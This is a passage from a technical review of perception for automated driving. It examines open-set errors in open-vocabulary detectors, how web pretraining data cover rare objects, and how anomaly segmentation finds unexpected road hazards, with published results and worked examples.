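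The objection holds for objects missing from the list. In the unknown-unsafe rate, a working alarm lowers $p_s$, the probability of hazardous behaviour, for scenarios that contain such objects, including scenarios no engineer thought of. It does so only if the car has a safe response to the alarm and false alarms don't cause hazardous braking. The alarm also doesn't help with a van that has a life-size picture of a person on its doors. "Pedestrian" is on the list and fits the picture very well, so nothing triggers the alarm.

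## Does an open vocabulary do away with unknown objects?

An alarm for unlisted objects would be unnecessary if the list included every object. A developer could try to write such a list, with "sofa", "mattress", "ladder" and other things that might fall off a trailer. Whether this would work depends on how the detector uses the list and how well it performs as the list gets longer.

### From image to labelled box

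In a two-stage detector, one network proposes regions and a second turns each region into a vector $v$, the region embedding. The text encoder has already turned every entry $q$ of the query set $Q$ into a vector $t_q$. The detector compares these vectors and gives the region the label

$$
\hat q=\arg\max_{q\,\in\, Q\,\cup\,\{\text{background}\}} v\cdot t_q .
$$

The background class is meant for regions that show none of the listed things, and the detector discards those regions. ViLD, an early open-vocabulary detector, represents this class with the word "background". Many others use a vector of zeros. The product of any vector with a vector of zeros is zero, so the background score is always zero, and the best query word has to score higher than that for the detector to keep the region.

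Suppose the first network finds the sofa in the lane, and the query set is "car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian, plastic bag". If one of these words scores above the threshold, the sofa gets the wrong label; otherwise it is dropped from the output. End-to-end detectors such as Grounding DINO also return boxes only for phrases in the prompt. *VL-SAM-V2* (2025) describes the whole family of detectors as detecting objects from a category list that humans supply. In robotics, according to *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025), users have to design prompts around the objects they expect, which is a limitation where unexpected objects appear.

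This brings back the closed-set assumption, because the query set is still fixed before the car encounters the sofa. It is fixed later than an older detector's class list was, and it is much easier to change.

### Taking the right answer away

Miller and colleagues measured what happens when a model's vocabulary lacks the names of the objects in an image. They tested every image twice. In the first run, they used all the dataset's class names and kept the correct predictions. In the second, they removed the names of whatever the image showed, so every prediction was an open-set error. A good confidence score should be high for the correct predictions and low for the open-set errors.

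The tests covered six classifiers, including CLIP, on 50,000 ImageNet images, and seven detectors on 4,952 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 classes. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct predictions, the classifiers' precision was between 46% and 58%, so about half of the predictions they accepted were open-set errors. When the threshold was strict enough for 95% precision, no classifier kept more than about 11% of its correct predictions.

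Precision depends on how many unknown images a test contains, and this test had more unknown images than correct predictions. If unknowns made up one image in 10,000, precision would be above 99.9% with the same models and thresholds. The share of unknown images that pass does not depend on how many the test contains, and it can be calculated from the published figures. CLIP made 31,023 correct predictions, and 95% of these is about 29,500. At 46.2% precision, about 34,300 errors passed with them, so 69% of the unknown images passed. For LanguageBind, the best of the six models, 53% passed.

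The test is also severe because it counts a nearly correct label as an error. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so when "husky" is removed, the model can still choose "malamute", which fits well. A driving system that calls a van a truck makes the same kind of error, and it will probably do no harm.

The detectors made between 112,923 and 1,485,600 open-set errors. Two detectors made the higher number, which is exactly 300 per image, and another two made exactly 100 per image. These are presumably the maximum numbers of boxes that the programs return, since Miller and colleagues set no minimum confidence. The totals are therefore less useful than how well confidence separates correct detections from errors. At 95% recall, the best detector, VLDet, had a precision of 21.9%, or about ten wrong boxes per image. At 95% precision, it made about one error per 13 images but lost more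 than half of its correct detections. Most of the seven detectors have a background class, which evidently did not solve the problem.

A developer also cannot rely on ordinary accuracy to pick a safe detector. The more accurate classifiers tended to be better at separating correct predictions from open-set errors, but this did not hold for the detectors. ViLD was the most accurate of the seven and the worst at separating the two.

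### Longer lists and nonsense words

Lengthening the list of classes can make the problem worse. Miller and colleagues added WordNet classes that were related to the ImageNet classes, though not their closest relatives, and repeated this with ten random selections. As the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate on known images and worse at separating correct predictions from open-set errors. Each added class is another wrong label that might match an image slightly better than the right one.

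The main benefit of a longer list is that it leaves out fewer objects. This experiment does not measure that benefit, because the true class was always missing from the list in the open-set run, however long the list was. Let $u$ be the share of objects that are not on the list and $e$ the share of listed objects that get a wrong name. If every unlisted object also gets a wrong name, the total share of wrong names is $u+(1-u)e$. Suppose a list of 100 names leaves out 1% of objects and the detector confuses 2% of the rest. The total is 3.0%. If a list of 10,000 names leaves out only 0.1% but raises confusion to 4%, the total is 4.1%. These figures are invented, and a developer has to measure both $u$ and $e$ for a real detector. Even with a higher total, the longer list might be safer if most of the added confusion is between similar vehicles, such as a bus and a coach.

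For detectors, the length of the list can matter a great deal. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports that Grounding DINO found 218 of 86,558 objects when the prompt contained all 80 classes at once, compared with 3,409 in a variant that queried them separately. Both results are poor because aerial images differ so much from the detector's training data, so the ratio may not carry over to street scenes. But *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports that GLEE, an older video model, did better on four public benchmarks with all the names at once than with one name at a time, perhaps because the names then compete for each object.

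A detector can also miss an object that is on its list because of how the name is worded. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested four detectors on the same images using different phrases with the same meaning, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle". For Grounding DINO, average precision differed between the best and worst wordings by an average of 23 points on one dataset and 30 on the other, and "traffic light", "car" and "person" were among the classes with the largest differences. OWLv2 varied by only about 5 points, so this weakness is not inherent in the approach. In an image of a person standing at a food truck, OWL-ViT, an earlier relative of OWLv2, drew the same box for "person" and "human", but with confidences of 0.199 and 0.087. A threshold of 0.10 would keep the detection for "person" and discard the one for "human".

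Miller and colleagues added meaningless words instead of real ones. They generated random strings such as "braxl" and treated a match with any of them as "unknown". They also tried random vectors, which don't pass through the text encoder. The table shows some of the results. It gives accuracy for the classifiers and mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, for the two detectors at the bottom.

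| Model | Added to the query set | Open-set errors | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 50,000 → 22,872 | 76.8% → 68.4% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 50,000 → 35,092 | 62.1% → 57.3% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 50,000 → 2,258 | 75.7% → 21.1% |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 1,485,600 → 239,118 | 43.0% → 40.1% |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 495,200 → 0 | 39.1% → 0.7% |

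Detic has a perfect record in the last row only because it detects almost nothing. ImageBind had a better tradeoff. At 95% recall, the share of unknown images it accepted fell from about 65% to 33%, while the share of known images it both named correctly and accepted fell from 73% to 65%. CLIP gained less than its error count suggests, because the random words mostly removed low-confidence errors that a threshold would have caught anyway. NegLabel refines this approach by choosing the extra words according to their distance from the known classes.

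### Newer detectors

All thirteen models date from 2023 or earlier. The closest equivalent test of a newer model is the evaluation of SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025. SAM 3 takes one noun phrase at a time and marks everything in the image that fits. The test set includes many phrases that fit nothing in the image but were chosen as likely to produce false matches, and a model loses points if it marks anything for them.

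SAM 3 separates the question of whether a thing is present from the question of where it is. One part of the network estimates the probability that the image contains the concept at all, and another scores each candidate object on the assumption that it does. The final score for candidate $i$ is the product

$$
P(\text{concept present})\times P(\text{candidate } i \text{ matches}\mid\text{concept present}).
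$$

If the first factor is near zero, every box disappears, however much a region resembles the concept.

Carion and colleagues measure the yes-or-no part with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. SAM 3 scored 0.82 and human annotators 0.94. If half the phrases were present and errors were equally common in both directions, these scores would mean 9% and 3% wrong answers. Training on plausible but absent phrases explains part of this ability. In shorter training runs, the coefficient was 0.44 without them and 0.68 with thirty per image, while the quality of the outlines hardly changed. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) trains a separate presence decoder for additional concepts, which requires images that someone has checked to confirm the concepts are absent.

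Older detectors did much worse on this test, even some that do about as well on COCO. LLMDet had an average precision of 55.6 on COCO but scored 6.8 on the new benchmark, which combines presence and localisation in one score. SAM 3 had 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on the benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because the benchmark comes from the same process that produced SAM 3's training data and counts only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, which not every detector is calibrated for. Still, the improvement since 2023 is probably real, and the results of Miller and colleagues should not be taken as the error rates of a current system.

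This kind of progress can be a drawback for a car, though. If the query is "plastic bag" and the lane contains a sofa, SAM 3 is more likely than its predecessors to correctly return nothing, which leaves the car with no box where the sofa is. A miss has then replaced an open-set error, and the miss is worse than a wrong label if that label would have been "car".

### Detection without a list

The developer could add a general phrase, such as "object", to the query set. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tried several such phrases on 179 real street images, each with one labelled object on the road. The table shows how many of these objects two of their detectors found, with the number of other boxes in brackets.

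| Query | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 154 (1,888) | 22 (0) |
| "object on the street" | 162 (2,033) | 133 (197) |
| "obstacle on the street" | 118 (1,562) | 9 (1) |
| "something on the street" | 100 (2,400) | 40 (71) |

Faster R-CNN, a classical detector, found 37 objects, so a general query to an open-vocabulary detector can be a large improvement. But YOLO-World found 133 objects with one phrase and 9 with another that a driver would think more fitting. Grounding DINO also produced more than ten extra boxes per image. Some of these are correct, since a parked car is also an object and the dataset does not label everything, but the planner would still have to work out which ones matter. In one image, Grounding DINO missed the large object that Mütze and colleagues had painted into the scene and marked some small leaves beside it.

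Prompt-free detectors need no query from the user, but they can still rely on a fixed list of labels. YOLOE's prompt-free mode first looks for objects of any kind, then labels each with the best match from a built-in vocabulary of 4,585 tags. *Identifying the Unknown* (Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) points out that many of these tags do not name objects.

Their own system, AnomNOVIC, generates a name for an object instead of retrieving one. A humanoid robot uses it at a table. The researchers took 7,500 pictures of the table without the target objects and trained a network to reproduce that scene even when they had pasted objects into the picture. The difference between the real and the reconstructed picture then shows where an object is on the table. A second network, NOVIC, takes that part of the picture and generates a name piece by piece, drawing on a dictionary of about 43,000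 nouns.

On 38 pictures with 48 kinds of unusual objects, AnomNOVIC found and named up to 82.6% correctly, compared with 14.2% for the best version of YOLOE. The comparison favours AnomNOVIC, which had learned what this particular table looks like. The results on the main test set are more informative. AnomNOVIC's average precision there was 88.2% when only the position of the bounding box counted, but at most 48.9% for the same version of the system when the name also had to be right. Finding the objects was evidently much easier than naming them, and some of the required names were difficult, such as "jello" for one cardboard box.

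A larger dictionary does not remove open-set errors, because NOVIC assigns a name to every input. The first stage, which finds things without naming them, is more promising for driving, but it depends on knowing the scene in advance. Allgeuer and colleagues showed that the camera can move, as long as the training pictures cover the normal variation of a fixed environment. They tested this inside an aircraft fuselage, which varies far less than a public road. The system also needs about half a second per image, and a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

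Finding unnamed objects is harder without a known background. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) tested detectors on a version of COCO with complete labels for both known and unknown objects. Its own method performed best, finding 39.2% of the unknown objects.

### When a car needs the name

If something solid is in the lane, a braking system mainly needs its position, size and speed. The earlier example used invented weights of one unit of harm for braking hard without cause and five for failing to brake. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is dangerous to hit, and suppose that braking for a real obstacle does no harm. Driving on then causes $5p$ units of harm on average and braking causes $1-p$, so the car should brake if $p$ is greater than one sixth.

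On these assumptions, a label matters only if it moves $p$ across that threshold. If half of all unidentified objects in the lane are dangerous, the car should brake for them, and it should still brake if one is labelled "sofa" or "mattress". The label "plastic bag" would change the decision, but only if fewer than one in six of the objects given that label are dangerous. Each sofa that the detector mislabels as a plastic bag raises this share. A developer could therefore let the car ignore an object only if it has one of a few labels, and test those labels much more thoroughly than the rest.

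*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) collects twelve cases in which automated vehicles failed or could be expected to fail. In one, a road parapet gradually narrowed the lane until the vehicle hit it. The vehicle needed only the position of the edge, not the word "parapet". In another, someone had put a panel with a realistic picture of a road across the real road. A name could do harm here, because "road" fits the picture very well.

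In other cases, the vehicle had to interpret what it detected. One vehicle stopped in flowing traffic because of stop signs printed on the back of a truck, and another could not interpret a traffic officer's gestures. A system that only measures where solid objects are would have handled the truck correctly, but it would also drive past real stop signs. The printed signs, and a car with a picture of cyclists on its rear, pose the same problem as the van with a life-size person on its doors. The right word may well be on the list, but the detector does not distinguish the printed image from a real object.

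### Writing the unknown into the list

Loukas and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise such cases as anomalies. They ran OWL-ViT on each image, turned the detected labels into a short scene description, and asked four language models to label the description "normal" or "anomaly" and give a confidence. All four classified the cases as anomalies, but often with low confidence.

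OWL-ViT's query set combined a general vocabulary of cars, signs, lane markings and the like with twelve phrases written for the twelve test cases, such as "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs". When OWL-ViT matched this phrase to the picture of that truck, the description already explained the anomaly, and the language model only had to agree that it was odd. Even with these tailored phrases, three of the four models gave the advertisement with cyclists a confidence of 10% or less.

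The study shows that OWL-ViT can match long, unusual descriptions to pictures, which is useful once a developer knows what to look for. But all twelve scenarios were known, in ISO 21448's terms, before the test began, and the study cannot show what would happen with a scenario for which nobody had written a phrase. The results also include no ordinary scenes, so a program that always answers "anomaly" would have got all twelve right.

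Even a tailor-made list of phrases can leave out the object that matters. In the twelfth case, a curtain of water sprayed across the road hides a pedestrian dummy, but the phrase for that case is "road maintenance workers operating water tanker trucks spraying water across a road", which describes the water and not the pedestrian.

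## How well does web-scale data cover rare things?

A query word such as "sofa" is useful only if the model has learned what sofas look like. Web-trained models recognise many things that nobody labelled for them. This may be because pretraining teaches a general ability to connect words with pictures, which would also work for things absent from the training data. Or the training data may be so large that they already include most of the things people test models on.

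Either a general ability or coverage in the training data would produce a high score on a test of common things. In the formula for the unknown-unsafe rate, a general ability would lower $p_s$, the probability of hazardous behaviour, even in scenarios that nobody has photographed, but coverage lowers it only for things that people photograph, caption and put on the web. People don't choose what to photograph based on how dangerous it would be to hit.

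### Counting concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. The concepts came from 27 test datasets and were mostly class names, such as "goldfish", and nouns from captions.

To search the captions, their program reduces each word to its dictionary form and indexes the captions that contain it. If a concept has several words, the program keeps only the captions that contain them all. To search the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags pictures from a given list of concepts. An image-caption pair counts towards a concept's frequency only if the concept appears in both. Checking both matters because captions often don't match their images. In LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned web images, 5% of the pairs have no concept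 in common between image and caption. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, the figure is 36%.

Udandarao and colleagues then compared these frequencies with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on the same datasets. On average, accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency $f$:

$$
A(f)\approx a+b\log_{10} f .
$$

Gaining $\Delta$ points of accuracy therefore requires multiplying the number of examples by $10^{\Delta/b}$, so each equal gain requires the same multiple of examples. For instance, if $b$ is 10 points and 1,000 examples give 40% accuracy (both figures are invented), reaching 50% takes 10,000 examples and reaching 60% takes 100,000.

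The pattern held for different image encoders and prompt wordings, and also when the team counted only captions or only images. But the cause might not be frequency itself, since a common concept is also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images. The team therefore took a dataset of 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially but still rose with the logarithm of frequency.

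Rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognise, which could explain part of the effect. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because frequency also predicted accuracy in a test with SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million computer-generated pairs with a different mix of concepts. The published lines show averages over many concepts, so an individual concept can lie far from them.

More than two thirds of the concepts almost never occur, relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tend to be rare in all four datasets compared, with pairwise correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. Two models trained on different web collections are therefore likely to share many weaknesses, which makes them less useful as a check on each other.

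To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 pictures of the 290 least frequent ones, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Larger models did better. Among the larger models, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts. At that rate, a 10-point gap would close after ImageNet accuracy rose by about 17 points.

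### The night snake

Counting only captions that contain a concept's exact name misses pictures that people describe in other words. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each concept and searched the captions for all of them. They then used a second language model to discard captions that used a word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" or "Tiger Woods" in a search for the animal. The team checked samples by hand and adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the captions they kept were correct.

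They found the same link between frequency and accuracy on most of the datasets they tested. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet is 60% to 80% overall, depending on the version, but below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. Generative models also did poorly on rare concepts. LLaVA 1.5, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder, failed on every one the team sampled. Its successors have been out for a long time and may do better.

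CLIP's limit of 20,000 pairs per search query reduced the number of examples of common concepts but probably did little for rare ones, because a limit can't add pictures that nobody has posted. Parashar and colleagues looked at the published statistics for MetaCLIP, a later model with the same kind of limit. The average query had yielded about 1,200 pairs, and more than half had yielded fewer than 50.

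The team also tried to improve accuracy on the weak classes. The simplest method is to query with a more frequent synonym, such as "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION-400M as "cash machine". A stronger method retrieves up to 500 pictures of each concept from the pretraining data, trains a small classifier on their CLIP image vectors, and combines that classifier with the usual text vectors. This adds no new pictures, but it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet, where "rare" means the least frequent 20% of classes.

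| Pretraining data | Method | Common classes | Rare classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Ordinary prompts | 64.8% | 55.2% | 9.6 |
| LAION-400M | Retrieval | 67.8% | 58.9% | 8.9 |
| LAION-2B | Ordinary prompts | 68.0% | 61.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-2B | Retrieval | 69.8% | 64.8% | 5.0 |

The rare classes reached 64.8% with retrieval and five times as much data, which is where the common classes had started. With ordinary prompts, the larger dataset added 5.8 points for the rare classes, or about 8 points per tenfold increase if the number of examples is the only cause. ImageNet is also a favourable case. Averaged over nine datasets, retrieval helped the common classes more than the rare ones, which widened the gap between them.

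Retrieval fails when there are few relevant pictures to retrieve. EuroSAT is a test set of satellite images with ten classes, and for two of them, annual crops and herbaceous vegetation, the team found at most one picture each in LAION. Retrieval left overall accuracy on EuroSAT unchanged at 51.5% and lowered accuracy on the rarest classes from 23.9% to 19.2%. LAION's satellite pictures are also much sharper than those in the test. A word can therefore appear in the captions even though its pictures look quite different from the camera's images.

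The method has a more basic limit for a driving system, because retrieval starts from a name. An engineer who searches for "sofa" has already thought of sofas, so the scenario has left area 3 before the repair begins. But once someone has identified a rare object, the repair can take relatively few pictures. On the logarithmic curve, adding 900 pictures of an object that has 100 improves its accuracy as much as adding 900,000 pictures of an object that has 100,000.

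These benchmarks can also overstate the danger. They count mistaking the night snake for another snake as an error, but a braking system rarely needs to identify the exact species.

### Removing pictures and retraining

To find out what a model can do with things it has never seen, researchers have to remove something from the training data, train a new model and test it on what they removed. A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't show this. Several researchers have run such tests with image styles, such as sketches and paintings. A sketch only roughly resembles a dark, rain-smeared camera image, but both make a familiar object look unlike its usual photographs.

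In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the web images that most resembled the test images. One test set, ImageNet-Sketch, contains drawings of the ImageNet classes. CLIP does far better on it than models trained on ImageNet's photographs, perhaps only because the web has many drawings. About 3.1% of the test sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet.

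To make the comparison fair, they deleted a web image $x$ whenever it was more similar to some test sketch $t$ than every ImageNet training image $y$ was:

$$
s(t,x) > \max_{y\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,y).
$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's image vectors. The pruning removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, which left the web data no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. CLIP retrained on the remaining images recognised 44.8% of the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. Close copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

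The deletion left many other drawings in the data, so this result is weaker evidence for a general ability than it looks. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, found that at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, or more than ten million pictures, consisted of drawings, paintings and other renditions.

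For the new study, the researchers tried to remove all renditions from the training data. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and kept only the 57 million images that a strict classifier called natural. They also cleaned the test sets. CLIP trained on this collection, LAION-Natural, recognised 17.8% of the renditions, compared with 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random web sample of the same size. On natural images, the LAION-Natural model did slightly better than the other model. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, which confirms that the missing renditions had caused the drop.

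The loss was about equally large at every training set size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would make up for it. If anything, 17.8% is too high, because the classifier's threshold allowed about 2% of the "natural" images, or about a million, to be something else.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the training mixture more finely. They started with a dataset made up almost entirely of photographs and added different combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches, while keeping the training set about the same size. With photographs only, CLIP recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding every style except sketches raised this to 30.1%, and also adding sketches, but only of things that were not among the possible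 answers, raised it to 36.9%. A model that had seen sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%.

The experiments used different data and test sets, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. But dividing each model's accuracy by that of the matching model trained with the missing pictures gives the share of accuracy kept without them.

| What the training data lacked | Year of the study | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Share that survived |
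|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images most similar to the test sketches | 2023 | 44.8% | 50.2% | 89% |
| Sketches of anything on the answer list | 2025 | 36.9% | 44.3% | 83% |
| All sketches | 2025 | 30.1% | 44.3% | 68% |
| Nearly all renditions | 2024 | 17.8% | 39.6% | 45% |
| All styles except photographs | 2025 | 19.5% | 44.3% | 44% |

The more images in or near a style the researchers removed from the training data, the worse the model did on that style, and the two experiments that left almost only photographs gave closely matching results. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the 2023 result was so good because CLIP could combine what it had learned from photographs of dogs with what it had learned from sketches of other things. Pretraining therefore teaches something general, but the model does best on images similar to its training data, and more than half of its performance on renditions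 depends on having seen renditions.

Sometimes almost nothing a model learns from one kind of picture transfers to another. CLIP recognised 50.7% of the doodles when it had seen other doodles of the same class, but 1.7% when it had not, even though its training data included photographs of those classes and doodles of other things. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles largely separately from other pictures, so what it had learned about a class from photographs did not help it recognise doodles of that class. A developer who tested only the classes with doodles in the training data would have concluded that the model handles doodles fairly well.

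Adding images of only some classes in a style can also lower accuracy on the others. When the added sketches showed some of the classes on the answer list but not the tested ones, accuracy was 28.1%, lower than with no sketches. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. If a developer's fog images contained only cars and trucks, a detector might similarly become more likely to mistake a cyclist in fog for a car. None of these studies tested this on road images, but it would be easy to check.

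Adding web data helps reliably only if the new pictures resemble the situations in which the model would otherwise fail. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP on six web sources and found that none was best on every test. Pictures from the stock-photo site Shutterstock helped most with sketches, and pictures from Reddit helped most with objects in unusual positions and surroundings. When they mixed Flickr photographs with LAION, the model's robustness to such changes fell between that of models trained on each source alone, even when the mixture was twice as large as either source.

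### Familiar things in unfamiliar places

A sofa and a motorway are both common subjects, but few pictures show them together. The usual measure of how often two words occur together, given how common each one is, is pointwise mutual information:

$$
\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} .
$$

Suppose one caption in 1,000 contains "sofa" and one in 10,000 contains "motorway". If the words were independent, 40 of 400 million captions would contain both. If only 4 do, the ratio of actual to expected captions is one tenth, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is negative.

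Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, generated pictures of many pairs of concepts and tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) in the captions, which measures how much more often the two concepts appear together than chance would predict. Accuracy differed by 14% between the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest. Generative models built on CLIP showed a similar but weaker dependence. According to *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), contrastive training itself encourages models to rely on co-occurrence, because an object's usual surroundings help match a picture with its caption.

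More encouragingly, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on real images with combinations of objects that never occur together in the pretraining data. They could accurately predict its performance from the frequencies of the individual objects, and they conclude that CLIP can recombine objects it has learned separately. The two findings are compatible, since CLIP can handle a new combination of familiar objects even though an unusual combination may still reduce its accuracy somewhat. It would probably detect a sofa on a motorway a little less reliably, but not fail completely.

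### From the web to the windscreen

None of these studies set out to measure how well web data cover road hazards, so applying their results to driving is an inference. Pretraining lowers $p_s$ most for things that are frequent on the web, whereas the unknown-unsafe rate weights each scenario by $r_s$, how often vehicles encounter it. These two frequencies can differ. For instance, drivers pass torn tyre treads on motorways far more often than anyone photographs them. The scenarios that contribute most to the remaining rate are probably much more common on the road than on the web.

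Some hazards, such as a half-collapsed noise barrier or machinery broken apart in a crash, are rare on the web under any name. The logarithmic relation suggests that a model will often name these wrongly. It is weaker evidence of whether a detector will find them at all, since a general query such as "object on the street" can succeed without the right name.

Other things are common in web pictures but rarely seen from a car. Most web pictures of sofas probably come from shops and living rooms, where the sofa is upright, well lit and close to the camera. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a car camera with a 60-degree field of view, a two-metre sofa 80 metres ahead is only about 40 pixels wide. At 100 km/h, the car covers that distance in less than three seconds. The sofa may also be upside down or poorly lit. Counting the word "sofa" in captions would suggest excellent coverage without measuring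 how many pictures show sofas in these conditions.

The removal experiments suggest that some of the ability would carry over, but the shares in the table are for drawings and can't be applied to images taken through a wet windscreen at night. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found in the 2024 study that the more photographs a model had learned from, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. If the same holds for driving, developers could make good use of what a model has learned from the web by adding a modest number of suitable road images of their own, though the doodle results suggest this isn't guaranteed.

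A hazard can also appear in many web pictures but in none of their captions. A photograph of a coastal road may show gravel on the bend, while the caption reads only "Our trip to Portugal". If no caption mentions gravel, contrastive training does little to make the image encoder represent it, and the text encoder gets no examples linking the word to how gravel looks on a road. Searching the captions won't reveal this problem. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their counts miss things that are in the images but not in the text, which also limits what a developer can prove by searching a training corpus.

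*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies this habit, known as reporting bias, in which people who caption pictures systematically leave out certain types of information. The study used linguistics and cognitive science to predict which types would be missing, confirmed that public training data lack them, and found that both contrastive and generative models do poorly on the corresponding reasoning tasks. It also found that annotators included more of the missing information when given different instructions. A developer could ask annotators to describe everything on the road surface, including what seems too ordinary to mention. The captions would then cover more hazards, but only those the annotators notice.

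## Do these models find unexpected hazards on the road?

Caption counts show only what a model had the chance to learn, but researchers have also tested web-trained models directly on road images. In some tests, the model has to mark every pixel of an unexpected obstacle. In others, it has to draw boxes around cars and pedestrians in rain, fog or glare, or flag images that look unusual as a whole.

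### Marking obstacles pixel by pixel

A segmentation network for driving assigns every pixel to one of a fixed list of classes, often the 19 used in Cityscapes, a collection of city street images. An anomaly segmenter also gives each pixel a score that should be high where none of the classes applies. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three benchmarks for this task. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, all from the internet. SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) has an anomaly track with 110 images and an obstacle track with 357. Fishyscapes has 1,030 images in its Static part and 375 in Lost & Found.

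Researchers in this field count anomalous pixels as positives, which changes the meaning of FPR95. Here it is the share of *normal* pixels that the segmenter flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so "false-alarm rate" describes it better. The other common measure, AUPR, averages precision (the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous) over all levels of recall (the share of anomalous pixels that the segmenter flags).

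A low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms. If the sofa 80 metres ahead is 0.9 metres high, it covers roughly 800 pixels. A 1,920 by 1,080 image has about two million pixels, so a false-alarm rate of 2% means about 40,000 wrongly flagged pixels, or 50 times as many as the sofa covers. Pixel recall can also be high when a segmenter misses a small object. If a cow near the car covers 100,000 pixels, a segmenter that marks the whole cow and misses the sofa has a recall of 99%.

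Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, use CLIP both to find an unknown object and to name it. Their method, Clipomaly, starts with a CLIP model that they fine-tuned on Cityscapes. The program compares the image vector at each location with the text vectors of the known classes and turns the similarities into shares $p_c$ with a softmax. It then computes the entropy

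$$
H=-\sum_{c} p_c\log p_c ,
$$

which is low where one class stands out and high where several fit about equally well. An algorithm called graph cut joins the uncertain pixels into a region, starting from the most uncertain 10% of the image.

The program then searches an image-tagging model's output or a dictionary for the word that best fits this region. It adds that word to the class names and segments the image again. Every pixel that fits the new word better than any known class counts as unknown. Like ZOC, Clipomaly extends its query set separately for each image.

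The search always starts from the most uncertain 10%, so even an image with nothing unusual gets a suspicious region. The second segmentation can correct this, and on ordinary streets it apparently does. On Cityscapes, the score for known classes fell only from 69.8% to 69.6%, and on another dataset from 64.2% to 62.4%. But like other CLIP-based detectors, Clipomaly probably cannot flag the life-size person on the doors of a van.

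He and colleagues use language for a different purpose, which is to prevent false alarms on clouds, trees and other ordinary background. Their method, VL-Anomaly, builds on Mask2Anomaly, a segmenter without language. They trained an additional module that brings the segmenter's features for each known class close to CLIP's text vector for that class. The anomaly score of a pixel is

$$
S = 1-\max_k\,\bigl(0.7\,c_k+0.2\,t_k+0.1\,g_k\bigr),
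$$

where $c_k$ is the segmenter's confidence in class $k$, $t_k$ the similarity between the pixel's features and the text vector of the class, and $g_k$ CLIP's similarity between that text and the whole image. He and colleagues set the weights by hand on the basis of several datasets, so the results may be too good if these included the test images.

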